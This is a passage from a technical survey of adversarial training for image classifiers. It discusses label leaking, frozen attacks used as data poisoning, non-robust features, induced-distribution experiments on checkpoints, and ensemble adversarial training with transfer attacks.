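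The logistic regression results fit the margin formula of Section 3. At a budget of 0.1, the standard model lost 3.4 points and the model trained on frozen attacks lost 14.6, so the latter probably relies more on the features that the attack can change. Frozen attacks encourage this reliance because, when the source model is linear, they shift all examples with the same label in the same direction, and that shift helps predict the label.

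The figures for frozen attacks are averages, and Rivas and Frank did not keep the values for individual random seeds, so we cannot tell how much the runs varied. They used only one dataset. They compared the models on clean and live inputs but not on the frozen copies, so the small network could still fit either the second or the fourth row of the earlier table.

The two kinds of training also differed in their data. The static dataset was eleven times the size of the original and included clean records, while live training used only attacked ones. A closer control would keep the static dataset's mixture but recompute the ten attacked copies as the model changes. Still, the gap at 0.1 is 18 points for logistic regression and 42 for the network, and the mixture alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

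### How a perturbation can reveal the label

An attack normally uses the correct label, because it works by pushing the model's output away from that label. The perturbation can therefore contain information about the label, as in the self-fitting experiments of Section 4.

The faint cat and dog patterns of Section 1 show how strong such a clue can be. Suppose the pattern moves every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8/255. A linear detector can multiply each value by the sign of the pattern there and add up the results. The pattern contributes about 96 to this total. If the colour values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the rest of the total has a standard deviation of only $0.25\sqrt{3072}\approx14$. The pattern therefore shifts the total by almost seven standard deviations, so the detector almost never gets the label wrong. Colour values in real images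 are far from independent, so the ratio would differ, but many tiny changes can still add up to a strong signal.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio saw this kind of effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained a large network on batches of half clean images and half images under live attack. After training with FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and attacking the images with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 raised its accuracy to 88.7%.

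They then replaced FGSM with a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, which does not require the correct label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under this attack, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks. They argue that a single step based on the correct label changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recognise, while multi-step attacks vary more.

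They count a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the correct label, but misclassifies it after an attack that did not. They revisited the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaks.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels, and calls it a natural result of adversarial training. On this account, training changes the network's gradients until a step in the attack direction lowers the loss over some range of step sizes. The two explanations are compatible, and an attack based on the network's own prediction can still reveal the label because the prediction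 is correct for most images.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended single-step attacks that do not use the correct label. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) still used FGSM because it did more damage than the recommended attacks in tests on both standard and adversarially trained networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that even without the label leak, single-step training can reach a degenerate solution in which a linear approximation no longer describes the loss, much as in the collapses of Section 4. Section 7 covers its remedy, which is to use attacks from several source models.

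In these experiments the attacks depended on the model being trained, so the model could influence the clues in its own training data. With a fixed set of attacks, the clues are there from the start and remain whatever the model learns.

### Frozen attacks with correct labels

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested how much damage such clues can do. They had a practical use in mind, since a social media company might want to alter its users' photos slightly before publishing them so that nobody could train a useful model on them. This is a form of data poisoning, in which someone changes training data to harm the resulting model.

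They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, froze it, and attacked all the training images with 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The images kept their correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on them from scratch scored 6.25% on clean test images, below the 10% expected from random guessing. One trained on clean images scored 94.56%. Random noise with the same budget reduced accuracy only to 90.52%, so the damage did not come simply from altering the images.

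The new model did learn from its training data. It classified 99.99% of the attacked training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean versions. This matches the low clean accuracy and high frozen accuracy in the third row, though the attacked images here came from the training set.

To find out what the model had learned, Fowl and colleagues used a targeted attack that pushed every image of a given class towards one other class. If the attack pushes dogs towards cats, for example, the attacked dogs have the features of cats to the source model, but their label is still "dog". The new model learns to associate those features with dogs, so it classifies clean cats as dogs. Its mistakes on clean images followed the same pairs of classes as the attack, and its clean accuracy was 7.25%.

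Pairing classes matters more when there are many of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ordinary PGD attacks reduced clean accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while targeted attacks reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks push images into a small number of classes, which makes the perturbations less useful for predicting the labels.

A strong attack is needed to do this much damage. On CIFAR-10, with the ResNet-18 as both source and new model, they found:

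| Frozen attack | Budget | Clean accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.56% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 8/255 | 6.25% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 4/255 | 40.14% |

Adversarial training typically uses around ten steps, so the lowest figures probably overstate the harm its attacks would do if they were frozen. The source models in adversarial training also differ, because the model being trained soon becomes partly robust. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained source, clean accuracy fell only to 81.79%. Section 6 examines this case using checkpoints from real runs.

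A little clean data also prevents most of the damage. When a tenth of the training images were clean and the rest attacked, clean accuracy was 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. This may explain why Rivas and Frank's small network kept its clean accuracy. One in eleven of its training records was clean, which was enough for it to learn to classify clean inputs but apparently not enough to make it robust.

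Live adversarial training avoids this problem because the attack changes with the model. Suppose the model has begun to treat cat features as evidence for "dog". Adding cat features to a dog image would now lower the loss, so a working attack stops adding them and adds whatever the model currently mistakes for another class. The model can't rely for long on a feature that the attack can reverse. Fowl and colleagues likewise explain that live training updates the perturbations, so the model must classify everything near each image correctly, while a model trained on frozen attacks only has to fit one fixed version of each image.

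They also ran live adversarial training on top of the frozen, targeted attacks. This restored clean accuracy to 83.01%, while the best of the other defences they tested reached 24.61%. The images were the same in each case, so the live attacks made the frozen clues much less useful. This agrees with the bound from *Better Safe Than Sorry* in Section 1.

### Attacked images with changed labels

Other experiments train on attacked images labelled with the class that the attack pushed them towards. These experiments are useful for testing what the perturbations contain, but they do not imitate adversarial training, which always keeps the correct label.

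In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain many non-robust features, which reliably predict the correct class until a small perturbation reverses them. People do not notice these features, but a standard model uses them because they help it classify images.

To test this, they chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. They trained new models on it in the ordinary way and tested them on clean images with correct labels:

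| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with a random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The visible content of a picture gives almost no information about its label when targets are random, and is misleading when they are fixed. If every dog is labelled "cat", a model that relies on visible features will classify clean images of dogs as cats. The models still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, which is strong evidence that perturbations carry information about the target class.

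Fowl and colleagues repeated the relabelling with their own attacks. Training on the attacked images gave 6.25% clean accuracy with correct labels, but 78.98% with the labels that the source model gave the images after the attack. Only the labels differed, so the images cannot have been too distorted to learn from. In another test, they trained a model without any pictures of cats. It still recognised cats in clean images because it had seen pictures of another class that carried cat features and the label "cat".

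There are three main objections to reading these results as evidence of non-robust features. One, from Gabriel Goh, is that with random targets the attack might also change ordinary visible features slightly towards the target class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that a model can gain a little accuracy this way. The objection applies less to the fixed-target experiment, because the visible features there mostly point to the wrong answer.

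Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models, and found that a new model trained on them could not learn to classify clean images. So some attacks exploit peculiarities of their source model and contain no features useful to other models. Ilyas and colleagues agree, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. What a new model learns from a fixed set of attacks therefore depends on which kind of perturbation the source model produces.

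Eric Wallace raised a broader doubt in the published discussion of the paper. He trained a model on unaltered images labelled with a source model's wrong predictions, and the new model still generalised to the original test set. Relabelled data may therefore work partly by distillation, with one model learning another's behaviour from its outputs.

An experiment by Fowl and colleagues gives some idea of how much this could matter. They labelled pictures of house numbers with the predictions of their CIFAR-10 source model and trained a new model on them. It scored 30.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images, well above chance, though its training data included no images of the ten classes. They emphasise that this is far below the 78.98% from training on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and conclude that the attacked images contain useful features. That is probably right, but the comparison also changes the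 pictures, and house numbers are poor training data for recognising animals such as dogs and cats. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 78.98% comes from the perturbations and how much from the source model's labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a fixed dataset that produces robust models. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained model represented the two almost identically. A new model trained normally on the adjusted images had good clean accuracy and was considerably more robust to live attacks than a standard model. When they used a standard model to build the dataset, the new model had almost no robustness. Training on fixed data can therefore produce robustness, but here the features in that data came from an adversarially trained model, which itself needed live attacks during training.

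### Fixed generators

A stored attack applies only to the image it was made for, but a learned generator, a network trained to produce perturbations, can also alter new images. DeepConfuse, an early example, trains a generator to make images useless for training and then leaves it unchanged. In the comparison by Fowl and colleagues, DeepConfuse reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.10%, which was less damage than their frozen PGD attacks caused. Training the generator also takes five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

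Fixing the generator does not always fix the training data. Wong and Kolter, two of the researchers who first described robust overfitting, designed a more flexible kind of generator in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020). They trained it on pairs of original and altered images, for instance the same scene under different lighting. It takes an image $x$ and a list of numbers $z$ that controls the alteration, and returns an altered image $g(x,z)$. Adversarial training then searches for the worst setting within a limit $\rho$:

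$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\rho}L\big(\theta,\,g(x,z),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The generator $g$ and the range of possible alterations are fixed, but the worst $z$ depends on the current parameters $\theta$. The training data therefore still change with the model, and everything in Section 2 about exact, tied and inexact attacks applies with $z$ in place of $\delta$. To remove this dependence, one has to choose $z$ without using the model being trained, either by drawing it at random or by finding the worst setting once on a frozen source model.

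Comparing these choices can show whether the live search helps. Suppose two models train with the same generator, one on random lighting and the other on the worst lighting for its current parameters. If both do equally well under the worst lighting, the live search added little. If the second does much better, the random examples did not cover the settings that matter.

For many real problems, a fixed alteration is the right thing to study. Fog does not change in response to a self-driving car's classifier, and a scratched lens leaves the same mark whatever the model has learned. A model for these problems needs to be accurate under the fixed alteration, but it doesn't need to resist live attacks too. A fixed alteration also suits Fowl and colleagues' original question, because a company that alters photos before publishing them cannot change them once someone has begun training on them.

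Such alterations can still leave clues to the label. If one hospital treats most of the seriously ill patients and its scanner adds a faint pattern to every image, a model may learn to recognise the scanner. A test set from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Researchers can check for it by applying each scanner's pattern to images of both healthy and ill patients and seeing whether the predictions change.

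## Training fresh models on the attacks of saved checkpoints

Most of the frozen attacks in Section 5 came from conventionally trained models. Tian and Mao instead froze the attacks from an adversarial training run at several checkpoints and trained a new model on each frozen set. They call this an induced distribution experiment because each set comes from the induced distribution $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ of one checkpoint. The experiment appears in their 2023 preprint, their 2025 paper for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), and chapter 4 of Tian's 2025 thesis. The preprint and the thesis differ in some of their networks, figures and definitions.

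### The experiment

1. Run adversarial training as usual and save checkpoints.
2. Choose one checkpoint $\theta_t$ and attack every training image and every test image through it, using the correct labels and the same PGD attack as the run.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture, from random initial weights, on the attacked training images. Use standard training and continue until the training error is zero.
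4. Measure the new model's error on the attacked test images.
5. Repeat for other checkpoints with the same training settings.

In Tian's thesis, the CIFAR-10 runs use an 18-layer pre-activation ResNet, a variant of the ResNet-18, and PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. The new models had these test errors:

| Source of the attacks | Error on test images attacked in the same way |
|---|---|
| No attack | 4.13% |
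| Epoch 0 (random weights) | 6.06% |
| Epoch 80 | 11.38% |
| Epoch 200 | 24.89% |

Every new model fitted its own training set perfectly, and no attacked image was more than 8/255 from the original. But the models trained on attacks from the end of the run had six times the test error of those trained on clean images.

The new model faces only frozen attacks, so a low error does not show that it is robust. At the end of the comparable run by Rice and colleagues, the live model's robust test error was about twice as high, at 51.4%. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can learn from the data a checkpoint produces, not how those data affected the live model.

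### The link to robust overfitting

Tian and Mao repeated the experiment at more checkpoints and on other datasets, with five random seeds each. Reduced ImageNet is their own selection of ImageNet pictures, grouped into ten broad classes such as dogs, trucks and spiders. These are the average test errors of the new models around the largest rise:

| Dataset | Network | Version | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
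|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Thesis | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 27.68% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | Preprint | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.89% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-34 | Both | 19% (epoch 80) | 48.99% (epoch 120) |
| Reduced ImageNet | Pre-activation ResNet-50 | Both | 21.65% (epoch 20) | 38.52% (epoch 60) |

The thesis gives two different error rates for epoch 80 on CIFAR-10, 11.38% and 3.6%. The lower one matches the preprint's figure for a different network, so it may be left over from that version. If 11.38% is the better figure, the rise by epoch 120 is about 16 points instead of 24. The average at epoch 120 is higher than the 24.89% at epoch 200, which suggests that the data became harder mainly in one jump.

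On all three datasets, the rise coincides with robust overfitting, which starts earlier on Reduced ImageNet. On MNIST, where a small convolutional network showed no robust overfitting, the new models' error stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, comparing rates of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. They used the Wide ResNet-34 in the preprint and the ResNet-18 in the thesis. Stronger weight decay reduced both the new models' test error and the robust generalisation gap, which is robust test error minus robust training error.

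This pattern is consistent, but the gap is not the same as robust overfitting. In the run by Rice and colleagues, training error under attack fell almost to zero, so the gap ended at about 51 points. Only 8 of those points came from test error rising above its lowest value. Test error reached that low shortly after epoch 100, during the period when the new models' error jumped. The induced distribution thus became much harder to learn around the time the live model was most robust on test images.

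A cut in the learning rate affects both the model and its attacks, so it could make both curves jump without either causing the other. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, robust overfitting had not appeared by the end of a run with a constant learning rate, but whenever the researchers cut the rate, it began right afterwards. If Tian and Mao's experiment were repeated on a run with a constant rate and the new models' error still rose, that would show that the attacks can become harder to learn from without causing robust overfitting.

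Varying the budget would be another good test. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reports that robust overfitting was worst at a budget of about 10/255 and milder at larger ones. If the hardness of the induced distribution drives robust overfitting, the new models' error should also rise less during runs at the larger budgets.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to a single class. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* instead attributes it to the live model memorising attacked training pictures after the learning rate falls. The model then learns to treat cat features as evidence for "dog", much as Fowl and colleagues' new models did in Section 5. An attacker can therefore make it misclassify a test picture of a cat by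 adding more cat features.

Under that account, if many training dogs were classified as cats before the cut, more test cats will be classified as dogs after it. The researchers found this correlation, which grew after the cut but stayed near zero in a run without one. If they are right, the live model's memorisation changes the attacks, and the harder induced distribution is at first a symptom of overfitting. That distribution could still worsen the overfitting later, because the live model has to train on it.

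Tian and Mao's claims vary in strength between versions of their work. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, they say their results validate the hypothesis that robust overfitting may be related to the changing data. In the preprint, they call the growing difficulty an important factor. They claim only a correlation in the UAI paper, which is as much as the experiment can support.

### Local dispersion

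Tian and Mao explain the growing difficulty by how inconsistently the attack treats nearly identical images. They add two independent samples of small random noise, $\rho$ and $\rho'$, to the same image, attack both copies, and measure how far apart the results are:

$$\tilde\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q_{\theta_t}(x+\rho,y)-Q_{\theta_t}(x+\rho',y)\big\|_2^2$$

This is the local dispersion of the attack at $x$. It equals twice the variance of the attacked image, summed over all coordinates.

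A training set and a test set might contain almost identical photographs of a cat. If the attack changes both in the same way, they remain almost identical, and what the model learned from the training photograph applies to the test photograph. If it changes them differently, the test photograph has a perturbation that no similar picture had during training. With a linear classifier, the attack moves both by the same vector, so the dispersion comes only from the added noise.

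Tian and Mao suggest that a deep network's decision boundary is fairly smooth early in adversarial training and becomes more irregular as the network memorises attacked images. Near an irregular boundary, a small change in the starting image can change the direction of the attack. The thesis also attributes this sensitivity to the sign function in PGD. Section 8 covers Tian's work on smoother attacks.

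The preprint and the thesis measure slightly different things. The thesis adds Gaussian noise to the image and lets the attack move up to $\varepsilon$ from the noisy copy. The preprint adds uniform noise of up to $\varepsilon$ but keeps the attack within $\varepsilon$ of the original image, so its measure shows how much PGD's result depends on the starting point. Both average over 250 pairs of noise samples per image.

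Dispersion and the new models' error both increased during training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Reduced ImageNet. In the preprint, dispersion fell on MNIST, where the new models' error stayed low. The thesis reports similar trends for noise with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

The changes were small in absolute terms. With the lowest noise level, the average dispersion on CIFAR-10 test images trended upwards but stayed between roughly 0.12 and 0.22. The noise alone would contribute $2\times3072\times0.001^2\approx0.006$, so nearly all of the dispersion came from the attack. A coordinate that moves up by 8/255 in one copy and down by 8/255 in the other adds about 0.004, so the range corresponds to between 1% and 2% of the coordinates moving in opposite directions.

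The preprint also found that attacked images moved closer to the originals during training, while the perturbations pointed in more varied directions. These data were harder for new models to learn, even though smaller perturbations might suggest a weakening attack, as in Li and colleagues' account in Section 4. Varied directions alone cannot explain the difficulty, because the directions also became more varied on MNIST.

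### What the bound can support

Tian and Mao support this explanation with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training sample and its expected loss on new data. The thesis version assumes the following:

- Each image is a slightly noisy copy of an unseen anchor image, which determines its label. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the anchor.
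- The training sample consists of $m$ independent draws from $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$.
- Every model in the class has a loss that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs and never exceeds $B$ in size.

For images with $d$ coordinates, the thesis then states that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_f \mathrm{gap}(f)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\tilde\gamma_t}+\frac{2(\beta\sqrt d\,\varepsilon+B)}{\sqrt m}$$

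The left side is the largest gap of any model in the class, averaged over training samples. The right side averages $\tilde\gamma_t$ over the anchors, so a more dispersed attack gives a weaker guarantee.

The preprint proves a similar bound for one model fixed in advance. Dispersion is irrelevant for such a model. Its losses have a standard deviation of at most $B$, so the average loss over $m$ independent examples typically differs from the expected loss by at most $B/\sqrt m$. This is already smaller than the bound's $2B/\sqrt m$ term, whatever the attack does. The bound also doesn't apply to a trained model, because training chooses the model to fit the sample.

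The thesis version covers trained models by including every model in the class, but its proof appears to contain an error. The proof multiplies the differences in loss by random signs, a standard technique for measuring how easily a class of models can fit noise. It should choose the worst model after the signs are known, but it averages over the signs first, which removes the effect of the class's flexibility from the bound.

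An example shows that the stated result can't hold for every class of models. Suppose new attacked images always lie at least 5 units from the training images. Suppose also that, for every possible training set, the class contains a model whose loss is zero on that set and $B$ at any distance of 5 or more from it. The loss can rise linearly from 0 to $B$ over that distance, so $\beta=B/5$. The gap is then $B$, but with 50,000 CIFAR-sized images and a budget of 8/255, the formula would limit it to less than 2% of $B$.

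Even if the bound held, it would explain little of the observed rise. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ is about 1.74, while the square root of the average dispersion goes from about 0.35 to 0.47 across the measured range. The bound would therefore grow by at most 6%, but the new models' error more than doubled between epochs 80 and 200. The case for dispersion rests on the intuition about similar images and on the measured correlation.

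### Attacks on images that the checkpoint has memorised

Tian and Mao treat the attacked training images and the attacked test images as independent samples from one distribution. But the checkpoint was fitted only to the training images. If the attacks came from the final checkpoint of a run like Rice and colleagues', a new model would train almost entirely on attacks that had failed against that checkpoint, then be tested on images where about half the attacks had succeeded.

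This mismatch could raise the new model's test error even if the attacks on new images were no harder to learn from than before. It would also explain why that error closely follows the robust generalisation gap. On MNIST and with stronger weight decay, the checkpoint treats training and test images more similarly, so the mismatch should be smaller.

The learning curves partly support this explanation. With attacks from epoch 200, the new model's training and test errors were already far apart by about epoch 20 of its own training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, training error dropped quickly to zero, but the gap barely changed. If the new model were just memorising a difficult dataset, the gap should have widened as it fitted the last training examples. The early gap suggests that the attacked training images contain something easy to learn that the attacked test images lack.

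Splitting the training set would test this. Researchers could run adversarial training on one half, use its checkpoints to attack the other half, and train the new models on that attacked half. The checkpoints would then not have been trained on the new models' training or test images. If the new models' error still rose with later checkpoints, the induced distribution would be getting harder to learn. If the rise disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect the checkpoints' memorization of their own training set.

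### Whether the perturbation reveals the label

The attack on a test image also uses its correct label, so the new model may be able to infer the label from the perturbation, a milder form of the label leaking in Section 5. If later checkpoints' attacks alter the images of each class less consistently, the label becomes harder to infer this way, and test error would rise even if the pictures themselves were just as easy to recognise. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Tian and Mao did not test it.

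Some indirect evidence supports this. Tian cites a finding that perturbations made on two-layer networks with random weights are linearly separable, so even an untrained network can produce perturbations with a regular pattern. In the preprint, the new models' error at epoch 80 was 3.6%, slightly below the figure of about 4% it gives for standard training on clean images. An attack that only made images harder to classify should not lower the error. However, the difference is small, and the thesis reports an error of 11.38% for the other network.

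The most relevant measurement is in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, which found that after the learning rate fell, attacked test images contained fewer and fewer features of the class the model mistook them for. A new model that relied on those features would have had fewer clues around the time Tian and Mao's errors rose. But the features belong to the wrong class, so they help identify the correct one only if each class tends to be mistaken for particular others.

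Other results suggest that the attacks give only a limited clue to the label. If a new model could reliably infer the label from attacks on the random network, its error should have been almost zero, but it was 6.06%, higher than on clean images. Fowl and colleagues' new model, trained on frozen attacks from an adversarially trained source, still classified most clean images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the images themselves. Label information in the attacks may well contribute to the low errors at early checkpoints, but nobody has measured how much.

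The simplest control is to test each new model on clean images too. If the model trained on attacks from epoch 80 misclassified 11% of attacked images but 40% of clean ones, it would clearly be relying on the perturbations. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the model never trained on clean images. A more direct control would be to train a classifier on the perturbations alone. If its accuracy fell from one checkpoint to the next, the labels would be getting harder to infer from the perturbations.

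Researchers could also remove the label from the attack by picking a class at random for each training and test image, with the correct class among the options, and pushing the image towards it. The perturbation would then contain no deliberate clue to the label. Using the checkpoint's own prediction in place of the label would not be enough, since that prediction is often correct. Random-target attacks would be weaker on average, so researchers should compare early and late checkpoints under the same random-target attack. If the new models' error still rose, readable labels could not be the main explanation.

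Tian and Mao's five repetitions show that the rise is reproducible, but each new model was trained and tested on attacks from the same source, so it may have learned the peculiarities of one checkpoint. To check this, researchers could train a new model on attacks from one adversarial training run and test it on attacks from the same epoch of a second run that differed only in its random seed. If error were much higher on the second run's attacks, the new model would have learned patterns specific to its source. Similar error on both sets would mean that the two runs produce similar attacks. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* made a related comparison, measuring the adversarial loss of two independently trained networks on the same 500 examples.

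## Using attacks computed on other models

A frozen set of attacks stops a model from influencing its own training data, but it also stops the data from changing. Taking attacks from other models gives researchers more choice, because the source can be a group of fixed networks, a second network that trains at the same time, or an earlier copy of the model itself. Attacks from any of these sources are transfer attacks, which are useful only if they also work on the model being trained.

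### Why attacks transfer

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes a model's loss by about $\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Write $g_S$ for the gradient of the source model and $g_T$ for that of the target, the model that receives the attack. FGSM on the source gives $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)$. To a first approximation, this raises the target's loss by the following fraction of what FGSM on the target itself would achieve:

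$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_S)\cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|_1}$$

If every coordinate of $g_T$ has the same size $m$, then $\rho$ is the share of coordinates where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share where their signs differ. Suppose the signs agree on 55% of the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, so $\rho=0.1$. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM on the target would add about $96m$ to the loss, and the transfer attack would add about $9.6m$. Random noise of the same size would typically change the loss by only $1.7m$, up or down, so even slight agreement between two models makes a transfer attack much stronger than noise.

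One reason to expect such agreement is that networks trained on similar images can learn the same non-robust features (Section 5). But an attack can also exploit properties specific to the model it was computed on. This may be why multi-step attacks, which follow that model's loss more closely, tend to fool it more often and other models less often.

### Computing a transfer rate

Researchers use "transfer rate" for several different quantities. Suppose an attack fools its source model on 80 of 100 test images and the target model on 40, including 36 that fool both. Without an attack, the target misclassifies 20 of the 100 images.

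| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Target's error on the attacked images | 40% |
| Rise over the target's clean error | 20 points |
| Target's errors divided by the source's errors | 0.5 |
| Share of successful attacks on the source that also fool the target | 45% |

Targeted attacks need a stricter measure of transfer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reports the target's accuracy for untargeted attacks and, for targeted attacks, how often the target predicts the attacker's chosen class. A low transfer rate does not show that the target is robust, however transfer is measured.

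### The degenerate minimum

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used transfer attacks to expose a failure of single-step training. A flexible enough network can reach the same low loss under a single-step attack in two ways. It can become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that one gradient step fails to find a strong perturbation. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum.

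They tested an Inception v3, a large image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet using single steps towards the least likely class. This attack reached 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with 19% on a conventionally trained Inception v3. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was also lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.13. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the loss had not simply become flat. But the gradients had become a poor guide to where the loss was high, which is the gradient masking described in Section 4.

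With a budget of 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under its own single-step attack, but 36.3% under attacks computed on a conventionally trained Inception v4. The transferred perturbations are within the same budget, so an attack that found the maximum would do at least as much damage. The network's own attack must therefore miss the maximum. A transfer attack that causes more errors than the network's own attack is a simple sign of gradient masking, but the absence of this result doesn't rule masking out.

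Perturbations computed on the network were also weak against other models. They raised Inception v4's error to 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from a conventionally trained Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, as well as making the network resistant to one kind of perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues then added a random step before the gradient step, without increasing the total budget. This raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient. On MNIST, a network trained against the randomised attack classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

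### Training with static sources

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attacks from networks that have already finished training. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the current model or one of the pre-trained networks as the source of attacks, and replaces half of the images with attacked versions. The pre-trained networks never change, so the model cannot weaken their attacks. The current model still supplies a third of the attacks when there are two pre-trained networks, and a quarter when there are three.

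The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column shows the highest error rate across five attack methods, with the attacks computed on networks that were not used to generate attacks for training.

| Network | Training | No attack | Its own single-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Live attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
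| Inception v3 | Live and two static sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Live and three static sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Live attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Live and two static sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Static sources lowered the error under transfer attacks by about seven percentage points for both networks. They raised the error under the network's own single-step attack, partly because the network trained on fewer of these attacks and partly because the attack worked better. On Inception v3, the single-step attack produced 13% of the loss that the multi-step attack produced with two static sources and 18% with three, close to the 19% for standard training.

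Gradient masking had decreased, but the networks were not robust. When multi-step attacks and the randomised attack were computed on the trained network itself, error was about as high as for networks trained with live attacks only.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the attacks from the model, because a third static source improved the worst transfer result by only 0.6 points. The MNIST results give mixed support. With one static source, the worst transfer error fell from 10.8% to 6.6% for one architecture and from 29.3% to 17.2% for another, but rose from 32.5% to 38.6% for a third. These experiments also don't show that a source must be static. A second network that kept training would also be separate from the model, and these results don't show whether it would work better or worse.

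They also prove a bound on the loss under a future attack, using results about learning from several data distributions and testing on another. The bound applies when the future attack is similar enough to the training attacks, meaning that no pair of models agrees much more often under one set of attacks than under the other. An attack computed on the finished model may not meet this condition, because it is designed around that model's weaknesses.

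The method did well against the transfer attacks of its time. The Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on images attacked by other participants.

Later attacks transferred much better. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) computed attacks on four conventionally trained networks together. One attack it tested had success rates of 91.3% and 90.1% against the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, and 86.6% against the Inception ResNet v2. These rates are not directly comparable with the error rates above, because the budgets and test images may differ, but the gap is very large. The defence had also been trained on attacks from two of the four source architectures.

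In 2017, attacking several networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible reason. Earlier methods averaged the networks' outputs, and differences between the networks' gradients could lead the search to a poor local maximum. The paper's attack reduces the effect of these differences and transfers significantly better on ImageNet.

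Resisting transfer attacks can still be a sensible goal if attackers have no access to the model. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defence against attacks computed on public models and tested it with 24 such models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. So attacks computed on the model being trained are not necessarily the best training data for this narrower goal.

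### Static and moving sources

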